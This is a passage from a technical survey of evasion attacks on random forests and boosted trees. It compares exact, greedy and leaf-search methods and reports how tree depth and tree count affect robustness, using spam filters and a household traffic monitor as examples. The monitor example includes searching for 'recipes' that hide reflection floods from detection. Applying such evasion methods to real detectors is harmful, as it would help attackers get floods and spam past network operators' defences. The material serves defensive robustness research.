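The misclassification constraint rules out leaves 1 and 3. Leaf 2 requires p₀ = 1 and p₁ = 0 and gives an objective value of 1. Leaf 4 requires p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 0 and gives an objective value of 4. The optimal attack therefore moves x₀ from 0 to 1 and leaves x₁ at 3. Under L0 distance, leaves 2 and 4 tie because each requires changing one attribute.

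For a forest, each tree adds its own leaf variables and constraints, but trees that test the same threshold share one threshold variable. These shared variables and their ordering keep the leaves compatible across trees. The misclassification constraint sums the leaf values of all trees. These values are 1 and −1 in a voting forest. In a forest that averages probabilities, each value is the leaf's spam probability minus 0.5. For the L-infinity distance, the program adds a variable that must be at least as large as the change in every attribute, and minimizes it.

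The solver first allows the threshold variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the distance. It then sets one threshold variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and repeats the calculation in each. It drops any branch whose lower limit is no smaller than the distance of the best change found so far. Once no branches are left, that change is provably the smallest. If the solver stops earlier, its best change still makes the model misclassify the input, but a smaller one may exist.

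The program can also exclude impossible inputs. For example, if a filter records an email's language in several yes-or-no attributes, exactly one of which must be 1, one extra equation enforces this. If a spammer cannot control an attribute, fixing its threshold variables prevents the attack from moving it across any threshold.

### A fast greedy search

The exact method can be slow, so Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a greedy attack for the L0 distance. At each step, it changes the single attribute that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, and it stops when the predicted class changes.

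A simple implementation would try a value in every interval of every attribute and run each changed input through the whole forest. Their faster technique, symbolic prediction, walks through each tree once and keeps track of what an input would have to satisfy to reach each node. It abandons a path as soon as the path would require changes to two attributes. In the toy tree, with input (0, 3), it finds two options:

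| Change | Leaf | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Move x₀ to at least 1 but below 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Move x₀ to 2 or more | 4 | 4 |

It never lists leaf 3, which would require changing both attributes. After collecting the options from every tree, the algorithm adds up the improvements for each attribute and interval and picks the largest total. For a forest of 100 trees with 1,000 tests per tree, this takes roughly 60 times fewer operations than the simple implementation, ignoring constant factors.

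The greedy attack chooses leaf 4 in the toy tree because that leaf has a higher score. This choice works well in L0 distance, but in L1, L2 or L-infinity distance the change is twice as large as the smallest one. An attacker with a budget in one of those distances would need a different search.

Even in L0 distance, the greedy attack can change more attributes than necessary. Suppose an email needs 3 more points to pass as legitimate. Three attributes are each worth 1 point, while two others are worth 4 points together but nothing separately. The greedy attack changes the first three attributes, although changing the other two would be enough. But it is fast, and Kantchelian's team used it to generate more than 11 million altered images for retraining a boosted model.

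### Moving from leaf to leaf

The attack by Zhang and colleagues starts with an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original input. The attack represents the current input as the list of leaves that input reaches, one per tree. At each step, it considers lists that differ in one leaf and keep the wrong answer, and it moves to the one whose shared box is closest to the original input. It stops when none of these lists is closer than the current one.

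The search can skip most trees at each step. The input can only get closer to the original by crossing a threshold that currently blocks it, so the search only needs to examine the trees that use those thresholds. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, with 400 relevant trees, the search considered about 368 neighbouring lists per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

The search can still stop too early. In the three-tree forest above, suppose it starts from an email with 8 links and 1 exclamation mark, which trees 2 and 3 classify as legitimate. It can improve this to 7 links and 2 exclamation marks, at an L1 distance of 6 from the original. The best answer, with 4 links and 2 exclamation marks, has a distance of 5, but reaching it from there requires changing the leaves of trees 1 and 2 together. Changing only tree 2's leaf leaves the email with 5 or 6 links and one "legitimate" vote,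 so the forest classifies it as spam again. A search that starts with fewer links finds the better answer. The attack therefore uses 20 random starting points and tries small random changes after the search stops.

On random forests, the results were close to the true minimum. The table shows average L-infinity distances over 100 inputs, with attributes scaled from 0 to 1, and the average time per input.

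| Data set | Trees, depth | Exact distance | Leaf-search distance | Exact time | Leaf-search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, depth 6 | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.008 s | 0.001 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000, depth 4 | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.335 s | 0.041 s |
| All ten digits | 400, depth 8 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 21.4 s | 0.056 s |
| Forest cover type | 160, depth 8 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 72.2 s | 0.037 s |
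| HIGGS | 300, depth 8 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 20.9 s | 0.011 s |

The largest gap was on HIGGS, where the ratio was 1.17, but both distances are so small that rounding could account for much of it. The gap was sometimes much larger on boosted trees. For the ten digits, the leaf search found changes 2.07 times as large as the minimum. The exact method was also slower on boosted trees. On HIGGS, it took 52 minutes per input for 300 boosted trees of depth 8 and 21 seconds for the forest of the same size and depth.

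Pigmans (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, tested how much the starting points matter on the same boosted models. He attacked up to 100 inputs from each of nine data sets, using 1,000 random starts per input. On breast cancer data, the attack found the true minimum for every input, within 50 starts on average, but on the data set with all ten digits, it missed the minimum for most inputs even after 1,000 starts. Other ways of choosing the starting points brought little lasting improvement. He did not test random forests, so the near-perfect results on forests may depend on which forests Zhang's team chose.

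### Attacking thousands of inputs

Calculating robust accuracy requires an attack on every test input, and most methods start from scratch each time. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up by reusing what earlier attacks found. The attacks mostly changed the same few attributes. In 10,000 altered examples for handwritten digits and another 10,000 for web spam, fewer than 10% of the attributes changed in more than 5% of the examples in each set.

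The method attacks a few hundred inputs and finds which attributes change most often. It then allows changes only to those attributes, on average 17% of the total. The other attributes of each new input keep their values, so the program can delete every branch that the input can no longer reach. The smaller forest is faster to search, and any change that makes it misclassify the input also makes the full forest misclassify it.

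The reverse isn't true, because a successful change may need an attribute outside the chosen set. The "pruned" version accepts these misses, and the "mixed" version runs the full search whenever the pruned search fails. Cascioli and colleagues tried both with the exact method and with Veritas, a heuristic search that looks for the most confident wrong answer within an L-infinity budget. On random forests for ten data sets, the speed-ups were:

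| Attack | Pruned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 3.0 to 11.8 times | 1.4 to 5.8 times |
| Veritas | 3.2 to 33.5 times | 1.1 to 6.4 times |

The averages were 9.4 times for the pruned version and 3.5 times for the mixed version, compared with 4.7 and 2.7 times on boosted trees. Across all models, the pruned version found a successful change for about 90% of the inputs that had one. For 10,000 inputs to the digits forest, the exact method took 36.6 minutes, the pruned version 6.4 and the mixed version 7.6.

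The researchers limited forests to 25 trees for the exact method, with a maximum depth of 10, to keep run times manageable. Even so, the full exact search took longer on the forests than on 50 boosted trees for most data sets, the opposite of what Zhang's team found. The boosted trees here had a depth of only 4 to 6, which may explain the difference. A long run time does not make a forest robust, because an attacker can use a faster search and accept a slightly larger change.

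Which version a defender should use depends on the measure. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget depends only on whether a successful change exists, and the mixed version gives the same answer as the exact search, apart from time-outs. Both shortcuts overestimate the minimal evasion distance. On the digits forest, the average distance was 0.006 with the full exact search and 0.023 with either shortcut. Veritas gave 0.289 in its own version of that experiment, close to the budget of 0.3, because it doesn't try to keep the change small.

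### The benchmark on digits 2 and 6

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on handwritten 2s and 6s and found that an accurate forest was easy to evade. They trained the models on 11,876 images of 784 pixels each and measured evasion distances on 100 test images.

| Model | Test error | Evasion distances |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
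| 1,000 boosted trees, depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest, 80 trees, maximum depth 22 | 0.20% | Exact |
| Combination of 60 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best found |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | Best found |

The forest and the boosted trees were the easiest models to evade on all four distance measures. Even logistic regression, which made more than seven times as many errors as the forest on unaltered images, was harder to evade. The support vector machine appeared hardest, but its distances and the neural network's came from approximate attacks, so the true minimum distances could be smaller. This doesn't affect the comparison between the tree models and the three linear models, whose distances are exact.

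The benchmark includes only one forest, so it can't show which setting made that forest fragile. Images also differ from most security data because an attacker can change each pixel independently.

The benchmark also doesn't show whether forests are easier to evade than boosted trees. On the same two digits, Zhang and colleagues measured an average minimal L-infinity distance of 0.121 for a forest and 0.065 for boosted trees, each with 1,000 trees of depth 4. That forest was less accurate, with an error of 3.7%.

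Cascioli and colleagues provide exact L-infinity distances for both kinds of model on ten data sets. On five of them, they gave both models the same budget:

| Data set | Budget | Random forest | Boosted trees | Harder to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.011 | Random forest |
| Fashion images | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.034 | Boosted trees |
| Vehicle | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.017 | Boosted trees |
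| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.006 | Equal |
| MiniBooNE | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Equal |

On the other five data sets, the forest always had the larger average distance, but also the larger budget. The averages include only successful changes within the budget, so a larger budget can raise the average even if the model is no harder to evade. The forests had 25 trees of depth 10 and the boosted models had 50 trees of depth 4 to 6, so even the five fair comparisons don't separate the effect of model type from the effects of the number and depth of trees.

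## What tree depth does to robustness

Deeper trees can make evasion easier or harder. They have more thresholds, so one usually lies closer to any given input. They also set more conditions on the path to each leaf, and an attacker who can make only certain changes may be unable to meet them all. Experiments support both effects, but they used different models and very different attackers.

### More thresholds, closer together

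A full tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 tests. For a forest of 100 full trees over 50 attributes, the count is:

| Depth | Tests per tree | Tests in the forest | Average thresholds per attribute | Tests that one email meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1,500 | 30 | 400 |
| 8 | 255 | 25,500 | 510 | 800 |

If an attribute runs from 0 to 1 and its thresholds are placed at random, the threshold nearest to a given value is on average about 0.017 away with 30 thresholds and 0.001 away with 510. These figures are rough because real trees are rarely full and use some attributes far more than others.

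Most of the added thresholds have no immediate effect on a particular email. Each tree applies one test per level to the email, which reaches a different leaf only if it crosses the threshold of one of those tests. Going from depth 4 to depth 8 increases the number of tests in the forest 17-fold but only doubles the number applied to the email.

Crossing one of those thresholds seldom changes the forest's prediction. Each threshold test belongs to one tree, and the leaf on the other side often predicts the same class. Even if that tree changes its vote, the forest's margin may be much larger than one vote. The distance to the nearest threshold is therefore only a lower bound on the minimal evasion distance. More depth usually reduces this bound, but the true distance can be far above it.

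In one comparison of boosted trees, the position of the thresholds mattered more than their number. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, trained two 1,000-tree models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The ordinary model had a depth of 4, and its exact minimal L-infinity distance averaged 0.064. The other model had a depth of 6 and room for about four times as many tests, yet its distance averaged 0.315 because it was trained using splits chosen to hold up when inputs change.

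Threshold spacing doesn't matter under an L0 budget, which limits the number of attributes changed but not the size of each change. Depth still matters because longer paths test more attributes. If each split is equally likely to test any of 50 attributes, a given attribute appears on an email's path in about 8 of 100 trees at depth 4 and about 15 at depth 8. Changing one attribute can therefore affect nearly twice as many votes in the deeper forest.

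### More conditions on the way to a leaf

Suppose a shallow tree classifies an email as legitimate when it has more than 100 ordinary words. A spammer can easily add such words. A deeper tree might also require at most two links. If the spammer's message needs five links, it can't reach that "legitimate" leaf. The spammer then has to find another one, along with compatible leaves in enough other trees.

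A deeper tree has longer paths but also more leaves, so it doesn't always leave the attacker fewer routes. The extra conditions on a path protect the forest only if they conflict with each other or with something the attacker can't change.

Extra conditions cannot stop an attacker who can change every attribute by any amount, because that attacker can copy the attributes of any legitimate email that the forest classifies correctly. Against such an attacker, depth can only change the size of the smallest successful change.

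### Experiments with small changes to any attribute

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used an exact solver to check ordinary random forests with maximum depths of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 and between 5 and 125 trees. For each forest, they looked for the L-infinity budget at which an attacker could evade it on about 10% of the test inputs it classified correctly.

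On three data sets, covering income, credit risk and payment fraud, this budget appeared to shrink as the trees grew deeper. On Ionosphere, a set of only 351 radar measurements, depth had no clear effect. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that small trees already learn enough from such a small data set and that further splits add little.

This is the most direct evidence that deeper forests can be easier to evade, but like any attack success rate, the measure leaves out the forest's clean errors. A deeper forest may get more borderline inputs right. Suppose a shallow forest classifies 80 of 100 emails correctly, and a deep one classifies the same 80 correctly plus ten borderline emails. A tiny change may be enough to evade the deep forest on nine of those ten, which is 10% of its correct answers. The budget then looks very small, although the deep forest still classifies 81 emails correctly,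 more than the shallow forest ever does. Comparing robust accuracy at one fixed budget would avoid this problem.

Chen and colleagues tested whether shallower trees could replace robust training. They trained ordinary boosted models of various depths and sizes on handwritten digits and attacked them with the boundary-distance method by Cheng and colleagues. The ordinary models were much easier to evade than the robustly trained ones at every depth tested. In models with few trees, reducing the depth also lowered accuracy considerably. In a separate comparison of two models, each with 200 trees of depth 8 and 98.0% accuracy, the attack needed an average change of 0.072 to evade the ordinary model and 0.373 to evade the robust one.

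The paper's depth experiment shows that shallow trees are no substitute for robust training, because it compares every ordinary model with robustly trained models. It doesn't establish the broader claim in its heading, that reducing depth does not improve robustness. A shallower ordinary model could still be somewhat harder to evade than a deeper one. Small differences between depths are also hard to interpret because the attack doesn't always find the smallest change that evades the model. On the ordinary model for digits 2 and 6, it found an average distance of 0.168, compared with the true minimum of 0.064.

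With robust training, greater depth can even help. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports the robust test error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. This error was lower at depth 4 than at depth 2 on every data set. Increasing the depth to 8 helped on only some of them, including two pairs of handwritten digits. On the full sets of digits and fashion images, the error kept falling up to depth 30. Part of the gain may come from better clean accuracy, which also lowers the robust error.

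### A traffic monitor with fewer weak points at greater depth

The strongest evidence that depth can help a random forest comes from Pashamokhtari's (2023) thesis, *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference*. Pashamokhtari studied a forest that monitors the network traffic of nine household devices, including cameras, light bulbs and a smart speaker. Every minute, the forest receives 16 attributes for each device. These are the packet and byte counts of eight kinds of traffic, such as outgoing DNS requests, which look up internet addresses.

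The forest predicts which device produced the traffic and gives a score, which is roughly the share of trees voting for that device. The monitor raises an alarm if the score falls below the device's average score in training minus one standard deviation. All 668,415 training records came from normal traffic.

The attacker wants to use one of the devices to flood a victim elsewhere on the internet. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends the device requests with the victim's address as the return address, so the device replies to the victim. One version uses SSDP, a protocol devices use to find each other on a network. The attacker knows every tree in the forest and adds harmless-looking packets so that the forest still classifies the traffic as normal.

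Pashamokhtari calls a successful combination a recipe. It gives lower and upper limits for the attributes, and any traffic within them contains the attack and passes as normal. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with the requirements of the attack, such as more than 1,000 outgoing SSDP packets.
2. It goes through the trees in a random order. In each tree, it takes the first leaf for the target device whose conditions fit the recipe so far, and adds those conditions to the recipe.
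3. If a tree has no such leaf, the search skips that tree. It never goes back to change an earlier choice.
4. It creates one example that fits the finished recipe and checks the forest's prediction and score.

The search also rejects impossible traffic, such as ten Ethernet packets that total 100 bytes, since each packet has at least 64 bytes. In a live attack, the attacker can add packets but cannot remove traffic that the device has already sent. This restriction applies when the attacker chooses a recipe, so it doesn't affect how many recipes the search finds.

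For the depth experiment, Pashamokhtari trained seven forests of 100 trees and ran the search on each. The results for the SSDP attack were:

| Maximum depth | Recipes found |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37 |
| 10 | 33 |
| 12 | 9 |
| 14 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 |
| 18 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 |

The pattern was similar for a second attack, which uses the packets that open TCP connections.

A likely reason is that longer paths are more likely to set an upper limit on the SSDP packet or byte count. These devices normally send little traffic, so an attack with 1,000 packets is probably above every SSDP threshold in the forest. It can then reach only leaves whose paths set no upper limit on either count. Suppose each test picks one of the 16 attributes at random and half of the branches set an upper limit. A path with 8 tests then has a 60% chance of setting no upper limit on either SSDP count, and a path with 20 tests has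 a 28% chance. Real trees don't choose attributes evenly, and many paths end before the maximum depth, but longer paths should still be more likely to set a limit. Pashamokhtari also found that adding missing upper limits to the trained trees was enough to detect all the SSDP attacks in the test, which supports this explanation.

The attacker also needs more than a simple majority of the trees. In the main model, the limits require a score of about 0.57 for one light bulb, 0.84 for the smart speaker and 0.98 for another light bulb. The search found no recipe for the second bulb in either attack. When nearly every tree has to agree, a few trees with conflicting conditions are enough to block a recipe.

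### Why the results differ

The four depth experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| Experiment | Model | Maximum depths | What the attacker may do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerlach and colleagues | Random forests | 3 to 9 | Change every attribute slightly | Smaller changes were enough at greater depth on three of four data sets |
| Chen and colleagues | Boosted trees | Various | Change every attribute slightly | Ordinary models were much weaker than robust ones at every depth |
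| *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* | Robustly trained boosted trees | 2, 4, 8 and up to 30 | Change every attribute slightly | Depth 4 beat depth 2, and greater depth helped on some data sets |
| Pashamokhtari | Random forests | 8 to 20 | Change attributes by any amount, but must include the attack traffic | The search found fewer recipes at greater depth |

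Model type alone can't explain why the effect of depth varies between experiments. Random forests became easier to evade with depth in one experiment and apparently harder in another, while some robustly trained boosted trees improved with depth. The range of depths may matter, because the two forest experiments overlap only around depths 8 and 9. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) reports that boosted trees often have depths between 2 and 10 and are typically much shallower than the trees in a forest. Results on boosted trees are therefore weak evidence about a fully grown forest.

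The attacker's task probably explains more. Gerlach and colleagues measured how small a change can fool the forest, while Pashamokhtari counted ways to hide a large amount of traffic and set no limit on its distance from normal traffic. Both results could hold for the same forest. At depth 20, a tiny change might make the forest confuse one device with another, yet the forest might detect every flood of 1,000 packets. An operator worried about floods would then prefer the deeper forest, but the operator of a spam filter whose attackers make small edits might not.

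The search method could account for part of the decline in recipes. Suppose the alarm limit requires the votes of two trees. One leaf of the first tree accepts traffic with at most 10 DNS packets, and another accepts traffic with more than 10 DNS packets and more than 5 clock-synchronization packets. The second tree requires more than 20 DNS packets. If the search starts with the first of these leaves, it finds no matching leaf in the second tree and fails, even though the other leaf would have worked. Deeper trees attach more conditions to each early choice, so they can cause more failures of this kind.

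Pashamokhtari reduces the problem by repeating the search with the trees in different orders, and using more orders did produce more recipes. But the thesis does not state how many orders the depth experiment used, so finding no recipe at depth 20 doesn't prove that none exists.

An exact search could settle the question, because the attack's requirements are simple extra constraints, but running time is a problem. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes one verification method whose running time grew 10 to 100 times with each added level of depth. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found their exact tool practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 on data with few attributes. An exact search might therefore be practical for a smaller version of the traffic monitor.

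Part of the decline in recipes may have come from the alarm rule. The alarm limits depend on the forest's scores in training, and a deeper forest may fit normal traffic more closely and score it higher. If the limits rose with depth, the attacker needed more votes. Counting recipes also doesn't measure their size. One broad recipe may be more useful to an attacker than several narrow ones, and the forest of depth 18 still had one.

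### Glitches in shallow trees

Shallow trees can also behave erratically. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch as an abrupt swing in a model's output while one attribute rises slightly. It involves three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one attribute, with x in the middle. The output either falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. The size of the glitch is

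min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|

where f is the model's output. A larger swing over a shorter distance gives a larger glitch.

One example comes from a boosted model for breast cancer with 60 trees of depth 3. As the average number of concave points in the cell outlines rises, the predicted probability of cancer changes as follows:

| Concave points | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|
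| 0.05069 | 0.80 |
| 0.05259 | 0.29 |
| 0.05390 | 0.71 |

Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, all three inputs have a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius. A standard error can't be negative, so no patient could have these exact values, even though the anomaly in the model is real.

A glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same attribute, one on each side of the middle input. According to the paper's proposition, these thresholds are in two different trees, but the proof does not establish this. A single tree of depth 2 can test an attribute twice and produce a glitch on its own. Deeper trees therefore create more places where a glitch could occur, but the trees' outputs must also combine to produce the swing.

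Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether a model has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, so keeping trees that shallow does not make the check easy in every case. They also found glitches in boosted models with depths from 3 to 8. A breast cancer model of depth 3 had glitches in 11 of 22 attributes, a bankruptcy model of depth 5 in all 16, and a machine failure model of depth 8 in 11 of 16.

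These figures show that shallow trees can have glitches, but not whether glitches become more common with depth. The models also differed in their data and number of trees, and none was a random forest. A glitch helps an attacker only if the output crosses the decision threshold near an input the attacker can produce.

### Limits on leaves and leaf size

A builder can also restrict a tree by limiting its number of leaves. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests, so 100 trees with 16 leaves each have an average of 30 thresholds for each of 50 attributes, the same as full trees of depth 4. However, an uneven tree with 16 leaves can have a path of up to 15 tests. A limit on depth restricts both the number of thresholds and the path length, while a limit on leaves controls the number of thresholds but allows some long paths. Testing the two limits separately could show which effect matters more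 for a given attacker.

Random forests often have no limit on the number of leaves per tree. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) tests a standard forest of this kind, with 100 trees, on breast cancer data. Its accuracy was 0.96 without an attack and 0.80 against the strongest attacker in the test. The experiment did not include the same forest with fewer leaves, so the effect of the unlimited leaves is unknown.

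The minimum leaf size sets how many training examples each leaf must contain, and raising it can remove the small regions that trees form around unusual examples. Suppose one legitimate email in the training data looks almost exactly like spam. About two thirds of the trees have it in their bootstrap samples. If those trees grow until every leaf contains only one class, they all vote "legitimate" for any email with the same attributes, so a spammer who copies those attributes gets through. With a minimum leaf size of 20, spam emails would normally outnumber the legitimate one in its leaf, and the trees would vote "spam".

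A minimum leaf size also limits the number of thresholds. With 10,000 training emails and at least 50 in each leaf, a tree can have at most 200 leaves. But the setting ignores distances, just as Gini impurity does, so a leaf with 50 very similar emails can still be so narrow that a small change moves an email out of it.

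## What the number of trees does to robustness

Adding trees makes a forest's vote more stable, but beyond a certain size it does little to make evasion harder. The new trees come from the same data and training procedure as the old ones, so on average they rely on the same attributes. If 60% of the trees in a small forest misclassify an altered input, about 60% of the trees in a large forest usually will too.

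### Random variation and shared failures

Suppose 60% of the trees the training algorithm could grow classify a particular spam email correctly. A forest is a random sample of those possible trees, so most of the trees in it may be wrong by chance. The probability of this is about 2% with 101 trees and less than one in a billion with 1,001.

An attacker can search for this kind of bad luck. If the spammer can move the email into 100 different boxes, each with an independent 2% chance of a wrong answer, the chance that at least one works is 87%. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring boxes share most of their leaves, but a very small forest can still have weak points that a larger one lacks. Adding trees removes these accidental weak points, but not those where most of the trees that the algorithm grows are wrong.

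For example, suppose that 80% of the trees test the share of dollar signs in an email. Changing that share can reach 80 of 100 trees or 800 of 1,000. It won't turn every vote it reaches, so suppose that it turns a quarter of all the votes from "spam" to "legitimate":

| | 100 trees | 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Trees that test the attribute | 80 | 800 |
| Votes for "spam" before the change | 70 | 700 |
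| Votes needed for "spam" to win | 51 | 501 |
| Vote margin | 19 | 199 |
| Votes lost through the change | 25 | 250 |
| Votes for "spam" after the change | 45 | 450 |

The margin is about ten times as large in the bigger forest, but so is the number of votes lost, and the email gets past both forests. If the change flipped only 10% of the votes, both forests would stop the email. A margin counted in votes is therefore misleading when forests differ in size. It is more useful to compare the margin, as a share of the trees, with the share of trees that one change can flip at once.

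Adding trees should not much change the share of votes that a move of a given size turns. A forest of 1,000 trees has more thresholds than one of 100, so the nearest threshold is on average about a tenth as far away, but crossing it changes at most one vote in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

### How correlated failures limit the gain

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove two limits on how often an altered input fools a majority vote of k models. Both assume that the altered input fools each single model with a probability of at most p, where p is below one half. If the models fail independently, the majority fails with a probability of at most

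(2√(p(1 − p)))^k

which shrinks quickly as k grows. If the failures of any two models have a correlation of up to ρ, the limit is

A / (A + k(½ − p)²), where A = p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With p = 0.3, the limits are:

| Models | Independent failures | Correlation up to 0.05 | Correlation up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 0.00015 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 1,001 | Below 10⁻³⁷ | 0.21 | 0.51 |
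| No limit on number | 0 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

Even with a small correlation, adding models soon stops helping much. Going from 101 to 1,001 models lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.24 to 0.21 at a correlation of 0.05, and hardly changes it at 0.2. The true failure rate may be lower, but it can also level off. For example, if an attack fools every tree on 30% of emails and no tree on the rest, a forest of any size fails 30% of the time.

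In a random forest, adding trees doesn't reduce the correlation between them, because each new tree resembles the others about as much as they resemble each other. Independence is also a poor assumption when an attacker looks for changes that fool many trees at once.

Testing the trees one by one can't establish how robust the forest is. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) warns against averaging the robustness of single trees, because two equally robust trees may fail in different parts of the attribute space. In an example from *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018), a spammer can evade one tree by changing one attribute, but must change two to evade a majority of three different trees. Adding 99 copies of each tree would produce a forest of 300, and two changes would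 still be enough to evade it.

### Experiments that vary the number of trees

Gerlach and colleagues' exact measurements on random forests of 5 to 125 trees fit this argument. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect on the size of the change needed to evade it.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that, on a collision-detection task, adding trees to a random forest made it slightly more robust, while deeper trees made it less robust. They measured robustness as the share of test inputs for which changing every attribute by up to 5% of its range could not cause a misclassification. One would expect a slight gain if the extra trees mainly removed accidental weak points.

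Pashamokhtari tested the number of trees on the household traffic monitor, where the attacker hides a flood of packets in normal-looking traffic. He trained six forests, with 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 trees and a maximum depth of 10, and searched each for recipes, the combinations of limits within which an attack passes as normal. The number of trees had almost no effect on the number of recipes, whereas greater depth had cut it sharply. He had thought that more trees might leave fewer recipes by adding constraints.

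He suggests that the difference comes from bootstrap sampling. As one tree grows deeper, it adds conditions within the same sample, and these are more likely to conflict with the rest of a recipe. A new tree trains on a different sample, so its conditions are more likely to concern something else. This may be part of the reason, but the samples aren't very different, since any two share about 40% of all the training records.

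The alarm rule is a simpler explanation. The monitor accepts traffic when a large enough share of the trees recognizes the device. A larger forest adds conditions for the attacker to meet, but it also increases the number of trees the attacker can fail to fool. With a limit of 0.57, that number is 21 in a forest of 50 trees and 129 in a forest of 300.

The thesis does not list the recipe counts for the six forests, and a count doesn't show how wide a range of traffic each recipe allows. A recipe that satisfies more trees combines more conditions, so it may allow a narrower range. A narrower range could matter in a live attack, where the attacker can only add packets. In Pashamokhtari's live test, the attack on one camera was impossible because the camera's own SSDP traffic already exceeded the recipe's upper limit.

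Boosted trees can behave differently. In the collision-detection experiment, adding trees made boosted models less robust. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports the same for models of 50 to 500 trees that predict house prices, although all the models had similar accuracy scores, between 0.84 and 0.88. The test checked whether changing six measurements of floor area by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by more than $100,000.

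The contrast may come from how the two models combine their trees. A forest divides each tree's contribution by the number of trees, so extra trees don't widen the range of its output. A boosted model adds the contributions, so each new tree can increase how far a small change to the input moves the total. Results on boosted trees therefore don't show that large forests are fragile. They also don't show that a small boosted model is safe, since Chen and colleagues, in their work on robust training, found ordinary boosted models much easier to evade than robustly trained ones at every number of trees they tried.

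### Forests on top of neural networks

Larger forests did clearly better in one experiment, but the attack did not target the forests. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the last layers of trained neural networks with random forests. The remaining layers turn an image into a list of numbers, which the forest uses as its attributes. The forests had 10 to 300 trees, with a limit of 100 to 10,000 nodes (tests and leaves) per tree.

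The researchers used a gradient attack on the original network to find small changes that made it give a chosen wrong answer. They then gave the altered images to the version with the forest. These are the results for AlexNet, a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with an accuracy of 83.4%:

| Trees | Maximum nodes per tree | Clean accuracy with the forest | Success of the transferred attack |
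|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 77.7% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 77.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 80.5% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 81.9% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 82.6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 100 | 80.8% | 6.6% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 82.3% | 5.3% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 82.7% | 4.8% |

Most of the gain in robustness came between 10 and 100 trees. With 100 nodes per tree, going from 100 to 300 trees slightly raised the attack's success rate. Fewer errors on unaltered images explain only a small part of the improvement. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the smallest forest would assign about 2.9% of images to the attacker's chosen class, and the largest about 1.9%.

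The low success rates overstate the protection for two reasons. First, Ding and colleagues counted a success only when the forest gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted a cat to pass as a dog and the forest answered "horse", the attack counted as a failure. Second, they set the attack's safety margin to zero, so it produced images only just past the network's boundary. A model with a slightly different boundary may classify many of these images correctly.

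A more basic problem is that this attack, like any transferred attack, did not search for images that fool the forest. Suppose the nearest image that fools the network is at a distance of 0.5 and the forest classifies it correctly. Another image at a distance of 0.3, in a different direction, may still fool the forest. Resisting the transferred attack is therefore necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

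The benefit of a larger forest also depended on where in the neural network the forest was attached. When Ding and colleagues placed it near the end of AlexNet, the transferred attack succeeded 36.1% of the time against 10 trees of 100 nodes and 36.9% against 300 trees of 10,000 nodes. For VGG-16, a deeper network, the rate rose from 48.6% to 57.3%. The late layers of a network amplify the attacker's change. In AlexNet, the relative difference between the original and altered images was 0.17 after the fifth layer and 0.50 after the seventh. All the trees receive these distorted values, so they probably fail on the same images, and adding trees may only make the forest give the wrong answer more consistently.

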